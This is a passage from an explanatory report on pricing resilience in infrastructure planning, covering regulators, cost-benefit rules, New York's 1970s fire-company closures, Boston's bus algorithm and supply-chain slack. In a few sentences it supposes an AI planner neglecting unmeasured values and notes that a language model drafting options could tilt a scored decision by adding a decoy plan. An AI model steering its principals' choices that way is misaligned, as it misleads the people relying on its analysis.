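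Australia also shows that a regulator can approve resilience spending without first putting a dollar value on resilience. Before the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) had set a value for long outages, its decisions for four distributors included A$322 million for resilience. It had asked companies to show that extreme weather made the spending necessary, that they had compared the options and that customers supported it. According to the AER's *Network resilience guidelines* (2026), the regulator accepted 72.3 percent of the A$693.2 million that distributors proposed for resilience in recent decisions. A person can weigh evidence of need and customer support, but a solver can't use it until somebody turns it into a budget or a constraint.

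### Where cost-benefit analysis goes wrong for networks

Even with a good price for each outage, the standard way of adding up benefits can undervalue resilience. *Better Resilience Evaluation* (McDonald, Timar and colleagues, 2020) examined this problem for New Zealand, where the government prefers cost-benefit analysis for large investments and earthquakes had recently done great damage.

Analysts usually multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results, so a loss of $1 million every year counts the same as a loss of $100 million once a century. But most people would pay more to avoid the rare catastrophe, because losing a dollar hurts more when one has fewer dollars left. Economists have often justified ignoring this with a result by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, who showed that the extra amount people would pay shrinks toward zero when a large population shares the risk.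 However, McDonald and colleagues point out that disaster victims often bear most of the loss themselves, since no scheme exists to compensate them fully. They describe a practical fix from flood planning, where analysts multiply the expected loss by a factor for risk aversion and test how much the decision depends on that factor.

Networks cause a different problem, because the value of one project can depend on another. A backup generator for a water pumping station is useless in an earthquake if trucks can't deliver its fuel. Suppose the generator costs 3, strengthening the road costs 3, and the two together prevent an expected loss of 10, but neither prevents anything alone. An official who judges each project separately will reject both, even though together they prevent more loss than they cost. A solver would choose both if its model included the link between the road and the generator.

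Prices from ordinary times can also mislead. When the price of water rises a little, households might use less by watering the garden less. If analysts use that response to value a complete loss of supply, they will value drinking water as if it were garden water. But McDonald and colleagues note that people often become more cooperative and resourceful in a disaster, which reduces the harm. Most, but not all, of these errors lead planners to spend too little on resilience.

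### Two governments revise the rules

In the UK, complaints about cost-benefit analysis have focused on how people use the results. The Treasury's *Green Book* tells officials how to compare spending options, often using a benefit-cost ratio, which is total benefits divided by total costs. A 2020 review found that government decisions were often "heavily reliant" on this ratio. The Treasury changed its guidance to say that the ratio alone wasn't enough to judge value for money, but HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) found that the over-emphasis on it had continued.

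Local governments and other critics complained especially about thresholds, such as a rule that a project must have a benefit-cost ratio of at least 2 to get funding. Officials then spend their time finding benefits they can express in money, and projects whose main benefits are hard to quantify lose out. The Treasury replied that a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that a project costs more than it is worth, because the ratio includes only benefits and costs that someone has priced.

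The review found no conclusive evidence for a related complaint, that the method favors London and the southeast. But it acknowledged that it couldn't easily show there was no such bias, because so few business cases were public. The review relied mainly on consultation, so it is better evidence of how officials experience the system than of how many good projects the ratio has stopped.

According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), the February 2026 edition of the Green Book says officials should not reject proposals for missing an arbitrary threshold. It also forbids using the benefit-cost ratio to compare proposals with different objectives, and adds summary tables that show unpriced effects alongside priced ones. The slow change after 2020 supports the institutional view, since officials kept relying on the ratio after the guidance said it was insufficient.

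The Treasury says the Green Book is not "an algorithm or a formula for making decisions", because ministers weigh whatever the benefit-cost ratio leaves out. If a department let a solver choose the projects, ministers would no longer do this. The solver would need a formula, and the benefit-cost ratio is the one most departments already have.

Prices can reflect decisions about fairness. UK transport guidance values an hour saved on a commute at £16 everywhere in the country, although commuters in rich areas would presumably pay more than commuters in poor ones. The Green Book also allows analysts to give extra weight to benefits for low-income households. An analyst can write either choice into a formula without having measured what fairness is worth.

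In the US, the federal energy regulator has instead required planners to measure more. Its Order 1920, issued in May 2024, covers the long-distance power lines that regions plan together. FERC (2025) explains that the previous rules were inadequate partly because they didn't require planners to consider the broader benefits of such lines. An early draft of the order listed twelve benefits that planners could consider if they wished. The final version makes at least seven mandatory, as Jenner & Block's *FERC Issues Final Rule on How to Plan and Pay for Electricity* reports. Planners must count:

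- other reliability projects and replacements of aging equipment that the line would avoid or delay
- a lower chance of shortages, or a smaller reserve of power plants
- cheaper electricity generation
- less energy lost in transmission
- less congestion when other lines are out of service
- less harm from extreme weather and unexpected conditions
- less need for power plants to cover losses at peak demand

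Hunton's *Divided FERC Issues Order No. 1920* adds that planners must look at least 20 years ahead and make a new plan at least every five years.

The list brings aging equipment and extreme weather into the calculation, as advocates of better specification want. It doesn't mention fairness between regions or what a landscape means to the people who live where a line would cross it. The order also doesn't require anyone to build a line that scores well.

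It is too early to know whether counting more benefits will change what gets built. FERC reaffirmed Order 1920 in April 2025, but challengers took it to a federal appeals court. Some argue that the order goes too far, and others that it doesn't go far enough. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* lists September 15, 2026 as the date of the oral argument. In June 2026, regions were still filing their compliance plans or asking for more time, according to Global Transmission's *US grid experts flag challenges as FERC faces lengthy Order 1920 compliance* (2026).

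### Value capture and hidden prices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a deeper objection to putting numbers on values. In work published in 2024, he describes "value capture", in which people with rich and subtle values encounter a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begin to pursue that instead. A utility manager who once cared about a dependable grid might come to judge each year only by its average outage time.

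If this happens, it undermines the test for bias that compares a planner's choices with those of a fully informed principal. Suppose the principal would originally have given maintenance half the crew hours, but an AI planner gives it a fifth. After several years of looking at charts of new connections, the principal may also want to give it only a fifth. The measured shortfall then disappears, although the crews do no more maintenance than before.

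The British complaints about thresholds are not clear evidence of value capture, because officials who search for benefits to reach a ratio of 2 may know that other things matter and just want the money. Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong when metrics replace values, but doubts that proxies are bad overall.

The strongest reply to Nguyen is that planners trade a value against others even when they refuse to put a number on it. Every plan for limited crew hours gives up some of one thing for some of another, and an observer can often work out the rate of exchange afterward. Great Britain's official standard for electricity supply, for example, allows an average of three hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. Suppose keeping one more megawatt of backup plant costs £60,000 a year. At the three-hour standard, that megawatt would supply 3 MWh a year that customers would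 otherwise go without, at £20,000 per MWh. If ministers buy enough plant to cut the shortfall to one hour a year, the last megawatt supplies only 1 MWh for the same £60,000.

The government has bought more security than the standard requires. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which advises it, reports that since 2014 ministers and the system operator have shown a preference for a "much higher level of security". So a value that the formula omits can still affect how much backup is bought, at least when politicians expect to be blamed for blackouts. An AI planner that met the three-hour standard exactly would buy less backup than people have been buying.

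But a price worked out from past decisions shows only what an institution did. PG&E's spending on substation batteries implied a very low price for preventing failures, and PG&E treated that as a problem in its own review. The reply to Nguyen shows that trade-offs happen anyway, but it doesn't show whether stating a price improves them.

A planner can also show the trade-off without first giving the value a number. In the example of the two districts, the city could require that no customer lose power for more than 12 hours a year. A solver would then send the crew to Southside, and its output could show that the rule reduced total service by 200 customer-hours. Residents could debate whether that loss was too large before agreeing on how much weight fairness should get.

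### Scoring the options

Multi-criteria analysis compares options without using monetary values. A team lists its objectives, scores each option against each objective, and usually combines the scores using weights. McDonald and colleagues note that the method openly depends on the team's judgment, and that it brings some structure to decisions that can't be made using prices. It can include fairness or attachment to a place without assuming that anyone would sell them.

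Weights cause much the same problems as prices, though, and the scales can cause more. Suppose a utility gives connections a weight of 40 percent and storm protection 60 percent. On each criterion, the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100. Plan A connects 1,000 customers and prevents 40 hours of storm outages. Plan B connects 600 and prevents 50 hours. If these are the only two options, A's weighted total is 40 and B's is 60, so B ranks first.

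Now suppose someone adds plan C, which connects 900 customers and prevents no outages. It is worse than A in both respects, but it lowers the bottom of the storm-protection scale to zero hours, so A's 40 hours now score 80 instead of 0. A's total rises to 88 while B's stays at 60, and the utility picks A, the plan with more connections. Whoever draws up the options, whether a consultant or a language model, can change the winner by adding a plan that has no chance of being chosen. Fixing the scales before anyone proposes a plan prevents this.

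Adding up weighted scores can also rule out compromises. If one plan scores 100 for connections and 0 for maintenance, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 on both, the third can't win under any set of weights, because its total is always 45 and one of the extreme plans always gets at least 50. Many people would still prefer the third plan, and a team looking at the table of scores can choose it. Multi-criteria analysis therefore works better as an aid to discussion than as an objective for a solver. A minimum score on each criterion would let a solver find the compromise too.

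### Plans that work in many futures

Planning under deep uncertainty is for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities or, sometimes, the objectives. In the National Academies' *Enhancing Urban Sustainability Infrastructure* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, Jorden Fischbach of The Water Institute of the Gulf describes it as running the usual analysis in reverse. Planners start with a plan and simulate it under many possible futures, rather than agreeing on a forecast and then finding the best plan for it. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, change it to reduce those failures, and test it again. Robust optimization instead judges each plan only by its worst case.

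The backup line shows how this can help when a price is disputed. Suppose the utility could instead keep mobile generators that cost $0.4 million a year and replace half the power lost in an outage. The table gives each option's yearly cost in millions of dollars, including the harm from the remaining outages.

| Option | Lost power at $2,039 per MWh | At $13,340 | At $35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0.20 | 1.33 | 3.50 |
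| Backup line | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Mobile generators | 0.50 | 1.07 | 2.15 |

The generators are best at the middle price and never more than $0.3 million worse than the best option. Choosing the line could waste $1.8 million a year, and choosing no backup could waste $1.5 million. People who disagree about the value of lost load by a factor of 17 could all accept the generators. Such an option won't always exist, but looking for one is often more useful than running another survey.

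Fischbach's real example is Pittsburgh, where heavy rain makes the sewers overflow. A 2017 study by the research organization RAND simulated the regional system under different assumptions about climate, population and land use. It found that overflows could already be up to 15 percent larger than official estimates, and future changes could add another 15 to 40 percent. It recommended designing for plausible future conditions instead of past rainfall. A later study found that green infrastructure, which uses soil and plants to absorb rainwater, was worth its cost in nearly all the futures it considered. The region could therefore identify such projects as promising without settling on one forecast, though simulations can't show how well they will work once built.

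The method is demanding for local governments. Fischbach says it requires data, simulation models, technical skill and long discussions with the people affected. Software can easily run thousands of simulations, but somebody still has to choose which futures to simulate.

People must also decide what counts as acceptable. A drainage plan could keep total overflows below the agreed limit in every simulated future and still flood the same neighborhood each time. A separate limit for each neighborhood would prevent that, but it might cost more or increase total flooding. Simulations cannot determine how much extra cost or flooding the other neighborhoods should accept.

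## Two cities that planned by optimization

In the 1970s, New York used mathematical models to help choose which fire companies to close. In 2017, Boston used an algorithm to propose new start times for its schools. People made the final decisions in both cities, but the models supplied estimates and some of the plans. Residents objected to what the models' objectives had left out.

### New York's fire project

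Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York rose 96 percent, from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the fire department's resources stayed almost constant. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, report that some companies (crews with a vehicle, usually an engine that pumps water or a ladder truck) answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. From January 1968 to September 1975, the city worked on the department's problems in a joint project with RAND, which had been known mainly for military work. Kolesar worked on the project, so the paper is an insider's history.

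RAND's first assignment was the overloaded alarm communications system, but the researchers soon decided that where fire companies were placed and how they were dispatched mattered more. They sat with dispatchers, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records on punch cards. Experimenting with real fires would have been dangerous, so they built a simulation in which they could move a firehouse or change a dispatching rule and see how response times changed.

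The simulation helped explain why a new engine company in the Bronx brought less relief than expected. Engine 82 was the busiest company in the city, so in 1967 the department put Engine 85 in the same firehouse, expecting to halve Engine 82's work. A year later, Engine 82 was still the busiest and Engine 85 was second. Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, quotes RAND's explanation that dispatchers had to send three engines to every alarm if three were free, but often only one was. The new company mostly went along as an unneeded second or third engine to trash fires and false alarms.

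The remedy was "adaptive response", which sent fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor. False alarms made up 30 percent of all alarms in 1969, so the policy could free many crews.

### The square-root law

The project's best-known result is a formula for the distance that the nearest available company has to travel. If *N* companies cover an area *A*, each covers about *A*/*N*, and distances within a patch of land grow with the square root of its area. The average distance is therefore roughly

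*D* = *k*√(*A* / (*N* − *b*)),

where *b* is the average number of companies busy elsewhere and *k* is a constant that depends on things like the street layout. Halving the distance takes four times as many available companies.

Closing a company therefore adds least to response times where companies are already dense. Suppose two districts each cover 16 square miles, *k* is 0.5 and engines average 20 miles an hour. The crowded district has 16 companies and the outlying district has four, but the crowded district has eight times as many alarms. The table shows the effect of closing one company. The last column covers nine alarms, eight in the crowded district and one in the outlying district.

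| Where the company closes | Available companies | Added seconds per alarm there | Added seconds over nine alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded district, no companies busy | 16 to 15 | 3 | 24 |
| Crowded district, eight companies busy | 8 to 7 | 9 | 70 |
| Outlying district | 4 to 3 | 28 | 28 |

In quiet hours, closing a company in the crowded district does slightly less total harm than closing one in the outlying district. When half the crowded district's companies are busy, it does more than twice as much. Closing the outlying company becomes the better choice once about nine percent of alarms come in such busy hours. This was a practical concern. According to a 1974 RAND report that Wolfe quotes, about half the companies in the Bronx were typically unavailable at eight o'clock on a summer evening.

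In 1975, the team added a firehouse-siting model, which could compare individual companies. It used a map of firehouses and alarm boxes, past alarm frequencies and a formula for travel time. On a trip too short for a truck to reach cruising speed, travel time is 2√(*D*/*a*), where *D* is the distance and *a* is the acceleration. On a longer trip, it is *v*/*a* + *D*/*v*, where *v* is the cruising speed. Analysts could remove a company from the map and see how much longer the others would take to reach each box.

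### Response time as the measure

The department wanted to prevent deaths and damage, but the models measured response time. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) acknowledges this, calling response time an "internal" measure that served as a proxy for "global" ones. *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* (Kolesar, 2012) credits the project with high impact, but its impact on the department's decisions is easier to establish than its impact on fire losses. RAND's researchers wrote in 1975 that they presumed faster responses would save lives and property, though "the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted in Thomson, 2012).

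They settled on the proxy partly because fatal fires are rare compared with alarms, and the outcome depends heavily on how long a fire burned before anyone noticed it. Around 1972, the RAND researcher Edward Ignall proposed comparing property damage with the distance that companies had traveled, to learn what a minute of response time was worth. He listed serious obstacles, including the lack of good records of how large a fire was when crews arrived. Wallace and Wallace (2017) quote his memo in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book.

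The planners couldn't say how many seconds of response time in a brick office district were worth one second in a crowded tenement, so they sorted neighborhoods into seven hazard classes and tried to even out response times within each class. An area with faster responses than others in its class could lose a fire company.

### What the city cut, and when

By November 1972, alarms had recently fallen a little, but budget pressure was growing. That month, the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. It also introduced adaptive response in areas with many fires. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), by members of the project, claims savings of more than $5 million a year, less work for the companies and a "more equitable distribution" of them.

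Wallace and Wallace say RAND's allocation model was the only basis for these changes. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) says the changes were "based partially" on its analysis.

The later cuts came from a severe fiscal crisis, during which the mayor's office asked for closings. In December 1974, the department planned to close eight more companies, and opponents asked a federal court to stop it. Judge Cannella (1974) held a hearing and, according to Wolfe, declined to block the closings. On July 2, 1975, the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 companies, but it reopened all of them within about two weeks. It closed seven companies that November. According to Green and Kolesar, by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

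The city cut staffing more than it cut companies. The uniformed force fell by about a fifth, from more than 14,300 in 1970 to about 11,500 in 1975, while Wolfe puts the loss of companies during the fiscal crisis at 7 percent. The city reduced engine crews from five to four and ladder crews from six to five. An engine with four firefighters can arrive as quickly as one with five, so the smaller crews would not show up in response times.

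### The critics and the modelers

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study the health of cities, have criticized the project since the 1970s. Their *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, published in *Management Science* in 1980, questioned the RAND team's professional competence. Joe Flood's 2010 book *The Fires* made a similar case to a wider audience. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time* summarizes the book's claim that John O'Hagan, the fire chief and later commissioner, used RAND's analysis to justify closings while whole neighborhoods burned. Wolfe, O'Hagan's daughter, wrote her rebuttal in reply to Flood.

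The Wallaces' main objection is that RAND measured response time only until fire companies reached the alarm box. Getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a one-family house. The models also used the average availability of companies, even for peak hours, and never the worst the city had experienced. Averages largely hide the worst nights, when a second fire grows while the nearest companies are busy with the first. Extra companies in a busy district are slack on most days but provide resilience on those nights.

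They also object to the data. RAND timed about 2,000 trips by 15 units, 11 of them in Lower Manhattan and none in the Bronx. Thirteen were ladder trucks and none were engines. Wolfe answers that the engines' odometers weren't precise enough and that RAND avoided burdening the busiest companies. Green and Kolesar say that later measurements in other cities supported the travel-time formula, and Wolfe adds that GPS data recently confirmed the New York results. The sample was unrepresentative, but RAND's travel-time estimates may still have been roughly right.

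One of the Wallaces' criticisms of the models is probably mistaken. They object to the assumption that two engines answered each alarm, saying that three remained standard until late 1974. But according to the complaint in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), a lawsuit against the first round of cuts, the city had reduced the standard response to two engines in August 1972.

Thomson quotes another complaint, that RAND validated its simple formulas only against its own simulation. *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models* (Ignall, Kolesar and Walker, 1978) describes this method as a good way to check whether a formula is accurate enough. Comparing a formula with a simulation can catch errors in the mathematics, but it can't show whether shorter response times save lives if the simulation contains no reliable link between the two.

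The location of the cuts is harder to defend. Thomson counts 35 company cuts in the 1970s, 27 of them in the areas with the greatest need. The Wallaces say that most of the lost companies had served poor neighborhoods, including Brownsville and the South Bronx. They also say that the companies the city later reopened were mainly in racially integrated areas that were starting to gentrify. Wolfe disputes that political influence decided which companies reopened. She counts ten companies gained and five lost in the Bronx from 1965 to 1977, and two gained and nine lost in Manhattan. But her count starts before the department added companies to cope with the fires, so it obscures some of what the Bronx lost afterward.

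A company that disappeared from a list may also have moved only a short distance. One Bronx ladder company became a new company at the same address in 1972. Others were "second sections", extra companies that shared a firehouse with another company. Closing one reduced a neighborhood's capacity but left a crew nearby.

The modelers' *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), by Chaiken and three colleagues, objects that the Wallaces had been repeating their allegations for more than three years. It also notes that the paper the Wallaces were supposedly answering barely mentioned New York. That is a fair point about the exchange, but it doesn't settle whether the closings made the fires worse.

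### Did the cuts burn the Bronx?

The Wallaces argue that the cuts triggered an epidemic of building fires and worsened a related epidemic of abandoned housing. They propose a plausible mechanism. A fire that crews fail to contain destroys more apartments and lowers the value of neighboring buildings. Owners then stop maintaining those buildings, which empty and burn in turn.

The cuts did not start this process, since alarms had nearly doubled before the project had any effect. The Wallaces themselves date the contagious spread of fires to 1968, when the department was adding companies, and describe widespread abandonment by 1970. The cuts could still have made an existing epidemic worse. The annual counts of building fires, which Wolfe takes from the department's reports, are consistent with this but don't establish it.

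| Year | New York City | Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 47,492 | 10,937 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 13,738 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 13,996 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 12,120 |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 10,054 |

Fires in Bronx buildings rose 28 percent between 1969 and 1976, then fell below their 1969 level within two years, though the fire department changed its categories in 1977. The city had rehired nearly all the laid-off firefighters by the end of 1976, which may have helped, but there were also fewer buildings left.

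Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of Bench Ansfield's 2025 book *Born in Flames*, presents strong evidence for another cause, arson for insurance money. A government-backed insurance program let landlords insure buildings for far more than they were worth. One landlord bought a building for $5,000, insured it for about 50 times that amount and hired a man to burn it. The Bronx lost about 100,000 homes to arson and abandonment between 1970 and 1981, but its public housing largely escaped the fires.

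Thousands of apartments that the city took over from landlords for unpaid taxes also escaped the arson wave. This matters because the comparison with public housing would be weak on its own, since public housing is often more fire-resistant than a tenement. Arson also declined once reforms made it less profitable. Slow fire response doesn't easily explain why ownership mattered so much. The fiscal crisis may also have contributed by leaving only 35 fire marshals to investigate arson.

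The death counts are also inconclusive. Deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, before the cuts, and were lower in 1975 (245) and 1976 (289). Wolfe cites a study that found 5.4 deaths per thousand building fires in 1972 to 1978, down from 6.1 in 1958 to 1971. But if the cuts caused more fires, total deaths could have risen even as the rate per fire fell.

Some of the critics' most dramatic evidence is unreliable. Gizmodo's *How Bad Data Caused the Fires That Leveled the Bronx* repeats the claim that seven census tracts lost 97 percent of their buildings by 1980. Flood says the number of buildings in one tract fell from 836 to nine. Wolfe shows that 836 was the census count of housing units, which rose to 1,009 over the decade.

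The cuts probably let some fires do more damage, especially after crews shrank in 1975, but landlords' incentives explain the overall pattern better. Nobody seems to have settled how many buildings the closed companies would have saved. Comparing districts that lost companies with districts that didn't would be misleading, because the city closed companies mainly where fires were already common. A better test would compare similar blocks at different distances from a closed firehouse, before and after it closed.

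The square-root law seems to have been a reasonable guide to travel times. The weak point was using travel times to infer losses, which the modelers knew they hadn't measured. The fiscal crisis determined how much the department had to cut, and the models influenced where the cuts fell. The models also made the closings easier to defend. Green and Kolesar say that the strong analysis helped defeat the lawsuits, but Wolfe says that the courts only refused to halt the closings while the lawsuits were pending, and that the plaintiffs later dropped the suits.

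### Boston's school buses

Boston Public Schools was spending more than $100 million a year on transportation when it invited outside teams to improve its bus routes in 2017. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won, and its members Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin describe their method in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019). For each school, the algorithm assigns students to stops and builds several sets of routes, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that buses can go efficiently from one school to the next. The district removed 50 buses and saved about $5 million a year, and the team reports that service for students stayed as good as before.

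The team then worked on start times, which largely determine how many buses the district needs. If three schools each need 20 buses and all start at 8:30, the district needs 60 buses, but 20 can serve all three if the schools start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The best time for one school therefore depends on the times of the others, and 125 schools with three possible times each can be arranged in more ways than any computer could check. The team used local search, which starts with one timetable and repeatedly looks for small changes that improve it.

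Besides saving money, the district wanted high schools to start later, because doctors had warned that early starts deprive teenagers of sleep, and it wanted fewer young children getting out late in the afternoon. The plan it published in December 2017 would have raised the share of high school students starting after 8:00 from 27 to 94 percent and cut the share of elementary students leaving after 4:00 from 33 to 15 percent. The designers also found that the old timetable favored better-off, whiter schools, and the new one would have spread the desirable times more evenly.

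But about 85 percent of schools would have changed their times, some by around two hours. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and let out in the early afternoon. Parents objected that they had arranged jobs and child care around the existing times and had less than a year to rearrange them. Thousands signed a petition. Before the end of the month, the superintendent withdrew the new times for the coming school year, but the district kept the new bus routes.

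The designers' paper presents the algorithm as a way for a district to explore trade-offs, and lists the school committee's unanimous vote for start-time reform among its results. But the actual timetable was far less popular than the principles behind it. In the *Boston Globe*, Joi Ito and Kade Crockford argued that people shouldn't blame the algorithm for doing what school officials had asked.

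This is largely right. The designers' formula can assign a separate penalty to each possible start time at each school, so it could have penalized moving a school far from its current time. The size of that penalty would have been hard to choose. Planners can survey parents about which start time they prefer, but the average answer gives little information about a parent who would lose a job over a 7:15 start. Keeping the old times also hurt families who already had bad ones, so a heavy penalty for change would have protected that unfairness along with existing child care arrangements.

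### Optimization, specification or institutions

New York's experience gives some support to the view that optimization itself causes neglect. Thomson describes a cycle in which the city adds fire companies where there are many fires, the extra companies shorten response times there, and the short response times make those areas look like the best places to cut companies. She finds the same pattern decades later. Of six companies that the city closed in 2003 and 20 that it proposed closing in 2011, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Her article appears on the website of the fire officers' union, which had an interest in preventing closings, but her maps use the fire department's data.

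Even so, neither city's planner drove the neglected value to its minimum, because people limited how far each plan could go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would predict that minimum for a full optimizer. In Boston, the measured goals included teenagers' sleep and a fairer timetable, which are not throughput, and the plan neglected families' existing schedules.

An optimizer can also protect resilience when it is designed to. On September 11, 2001, more than 200 fire companies, about half the city's total, went to the World Trade Center. An algorithm that the RAND team had designed in the 1970s helped the department move several dozen of the remaining companies into the areas left uncovered. Green and Kolesar credit the algorithm, the chiefs' judgment, and the firefighters' work with keeping protection adequate in the rest of the city.

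The clearest support for the case for better specification is a model that Kenneth Rider, another member of the RAND team, published in 1976. Planners could adjust a setting to favor the shortest average travel time for the city, equal average times in every region, or a balance between them. In the two-district example, a planner with 20 companies gets the shortest citywide average by putting 16 in the crowded district and four in the outlying one, which gives average travel times of 90 and 180 seconds. Putting ten companies in each district makes both averages 114 seconds. The citywide average then rises from 100 to 114 seconds, because most alarms come from the district that lost companies.

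A fire chief could compare the two plans, and others in between, and choose one. The setting made "equitable" a visible choice and showed how many seconds it would add. It still couldn't show how many lives would be lost, and a more careful formula couldn't have made up for the damage records that Ignall lacked.

Specifications also degrade over time. When Green and Kolesar visited the fire department around 2003, analysts were still using the siting model to support closings, but it could no longer weight response times by the number of fires. Nobody understood the old code well enough to fix this, so the analysts adjusted the results by hand. An unweighted average counts a district with one fire a month the same as a district with one a day, which makes closings in busy districts look less harmful than they are.

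The institutional view explains much of what happened in New York. RAND found early on that the city kept the same number of fire companies on duty around the clock, even though fires peaked in the evening. Its team devised several ways to match staffing to demand, which might have protected busy neighborhoods at little extra cost, but the firefighters' union blocked them all. In 1981, the mayor's office wanted to put one police officer in each patrol car instead of two. Green and Kolesar calculated that the city would need about 40 percent more cars and recommended a limited trial. The office was eager to show savings before an election, so it went ahead anyway, and it withheld part of Green and Kolesar's pay when they refused to support the plan.

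But institutions can also correct a plan, as Boston's did within weeks. Nine months before the timetable took effect, parents there could see exactly how it would affect them. Tenants in the Bronx had no comparable warning that the nearest available fire engine would be farther away on a busy night. New York residents did protest when firehouses closed, but the city could point to a small change in average response time.

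## Lean supply chains and railroads under disruption

Closing a New York fire company did the most harm on busy nights, when few other companies were free. Factories and railroads also have to decide how much spare capacity to pay for in ordinary weeks. Over the past few decades, many of their managers deliberately cut that capacity, and some of the drawbacks became clear during later disruptions.

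### The arithmetic of slack

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why the last bit of spare capacity matters so much. In its simplest model, one crew handles jobs one at a time, and both the arrival times and the lengths of the jobs are random. If the crew is busy a fraction *ρ* of the time, the average number of jobs waiting or in progress is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*). A new job waits for all of these and then takes its own turn, so its average time from arrival to completion is 1/(1 − *ρ*) times the average job length.

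A similar formula gives the recovery time after a stoppage. If the crew can't work for a day, *ρ* days' worth of work piles up. When the crew returns, new jobs take a fraction *ρ* of its time and leave 1 − *ρ* for the backlog, so catching up takes *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) days.

| Utilization | Average time in system (job lengths) | Days to catch up after a one-day stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 4 |
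| 90% | 10 | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 |

Suppose two depots each receive 100 jobs a day. One has the staff to do 125 and the other just over 105, so they run at 80 and 95 percent utilization. In a normal week, both complete 700 jobs, and if costs are proportional to capacity, the leaner depot costs about 16 percent less to run. Then a flood closes both for a day. Each reopens with 100 jobs waiting. The first depot catches up in 4 days and the leaner one in 19, and the total delay to customers is four times as large at the leaner depot. If the flood comes early in the month, both depots will still have finished the same number of jobs by the end of the month, so even monthly throughput doesn't show the difference.

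The difference between the depots would show up in waiting times. If both work around the clock, the average job in a normal week takes about one hour at the first depot and more than four and a half hours at the leaner one. A planner that puts a price on delay will therefore pay for some spare capacity. Let *λ* be the number of jobs that arrive each day, *c* the daily cost of being able to do one more job a day, and *h* the cost of each day a job spends at the depot. The spare capacity that minimizes total cost is then √(*hλ*/*c*) jobs a day.

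With 100 jobs a day and *h* four times as large as *c*, this comes to spare capacity for 20 jobs a day. A planner that undervalued delay by a factor of four would still provide spare capacity for 10, at a total cost only about 7 percent above the minimum. A planner that assigned no cost to delay would provide none, and its backlog would grow without limit. But the formula covers only ordinary fluctuations, so floods would need a separate term.

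The model overstates some of the delay. If all jobs were the same length, the average time at 95 percent utilization would be 10.5 job lengths instead of 20. A real depot could also catch up faster by paying overtime.

Factories are more exposed to disruption than depots because they need many suppliers at once. If a product requires 100 parts, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of arriving on time, there is only a 37 percent chance that all of them do. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (2026) models a network of firms whose capacity fluctuates. Larger fluctuations reduce the demand the network can meet, especially when it has many firms, and the study concludes that steady capacity matters more than a higher average. It leaves firms that lose capacity together because they share a power grid to later work.

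### Just-in-time production

Toyota developed just-in-time production in the decades after World War II. Each stage makes or orders parts only as the next stage uses them. A worker who takes parts from a container sends its card, called a kanban, back to the stage that made them to order replacements. The number of cards in circulation limits how much stock can build up.

Small stocks save money on storage, but Toyota also wanted them because they expose problems. Suppose a machine starts stamping crooked doors, and the assembly line uses 500 doors a day. If the factory keeps 2,000 doors in stock, workers won't reach a crooked one for four days, and by then the machine will have made 2,000 crooked doors. With 50 in stock, they will find out within a few hours. *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* (Shirouzu, Reuters, March 2021) cites a Toyota spokesman who said lean inventories were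 partly meant to make the company sensitive to risks in its supply chain, so that it could find the worst bottlenecks and avoid them.

The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, gives another reason, the "bullwhip effect." Small changes in what customers buy can turn into large swings in orders further up a supply chain. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock. If sales rise to 110, the shop needs 20 more units in stock, so it orders 130 that week. A supplier following the same rule then orders 190, so a 10 percent rise in sales has become a 90 percent rise in orders. If both kept only half a week's stock, the supplier's order would rise by about 23 percent.

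Richard Schonberger, who wrote an early English-language book on Toyota's production system in 1982, argues on the website of ASQ, a quality management association, that production should follow what customers actually buy and that low inventory isn't the essence of the system. He says many companies that call themselves lean lack the flexibility to respond to changes in demand. A planner told to minimize inventory would copy the part of the system that is easiest to measure, and could easily miss the quick response that made small stocks workable.

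### The 2011 earthquake

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami devastated northeastern Japan. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues estimate that the disaster took 0.47 percentage points off Japan's economic growth, including losses that spread to the suppliers and customers of damaged firms. *Stock market reaction to supply chain disruptions* (Hendricks, Jacobs and Singhal, 2019) examined 470 firms around the world that the business press had identified as affected. Firms with disrupted supply chains lost an average of 5.21 percent of their market value within a month. The average was 9.32 percent for Japanese firms and 3.73 percent for the others. The disruption was expensive, but these figures don't show whether lean firms suffered more.

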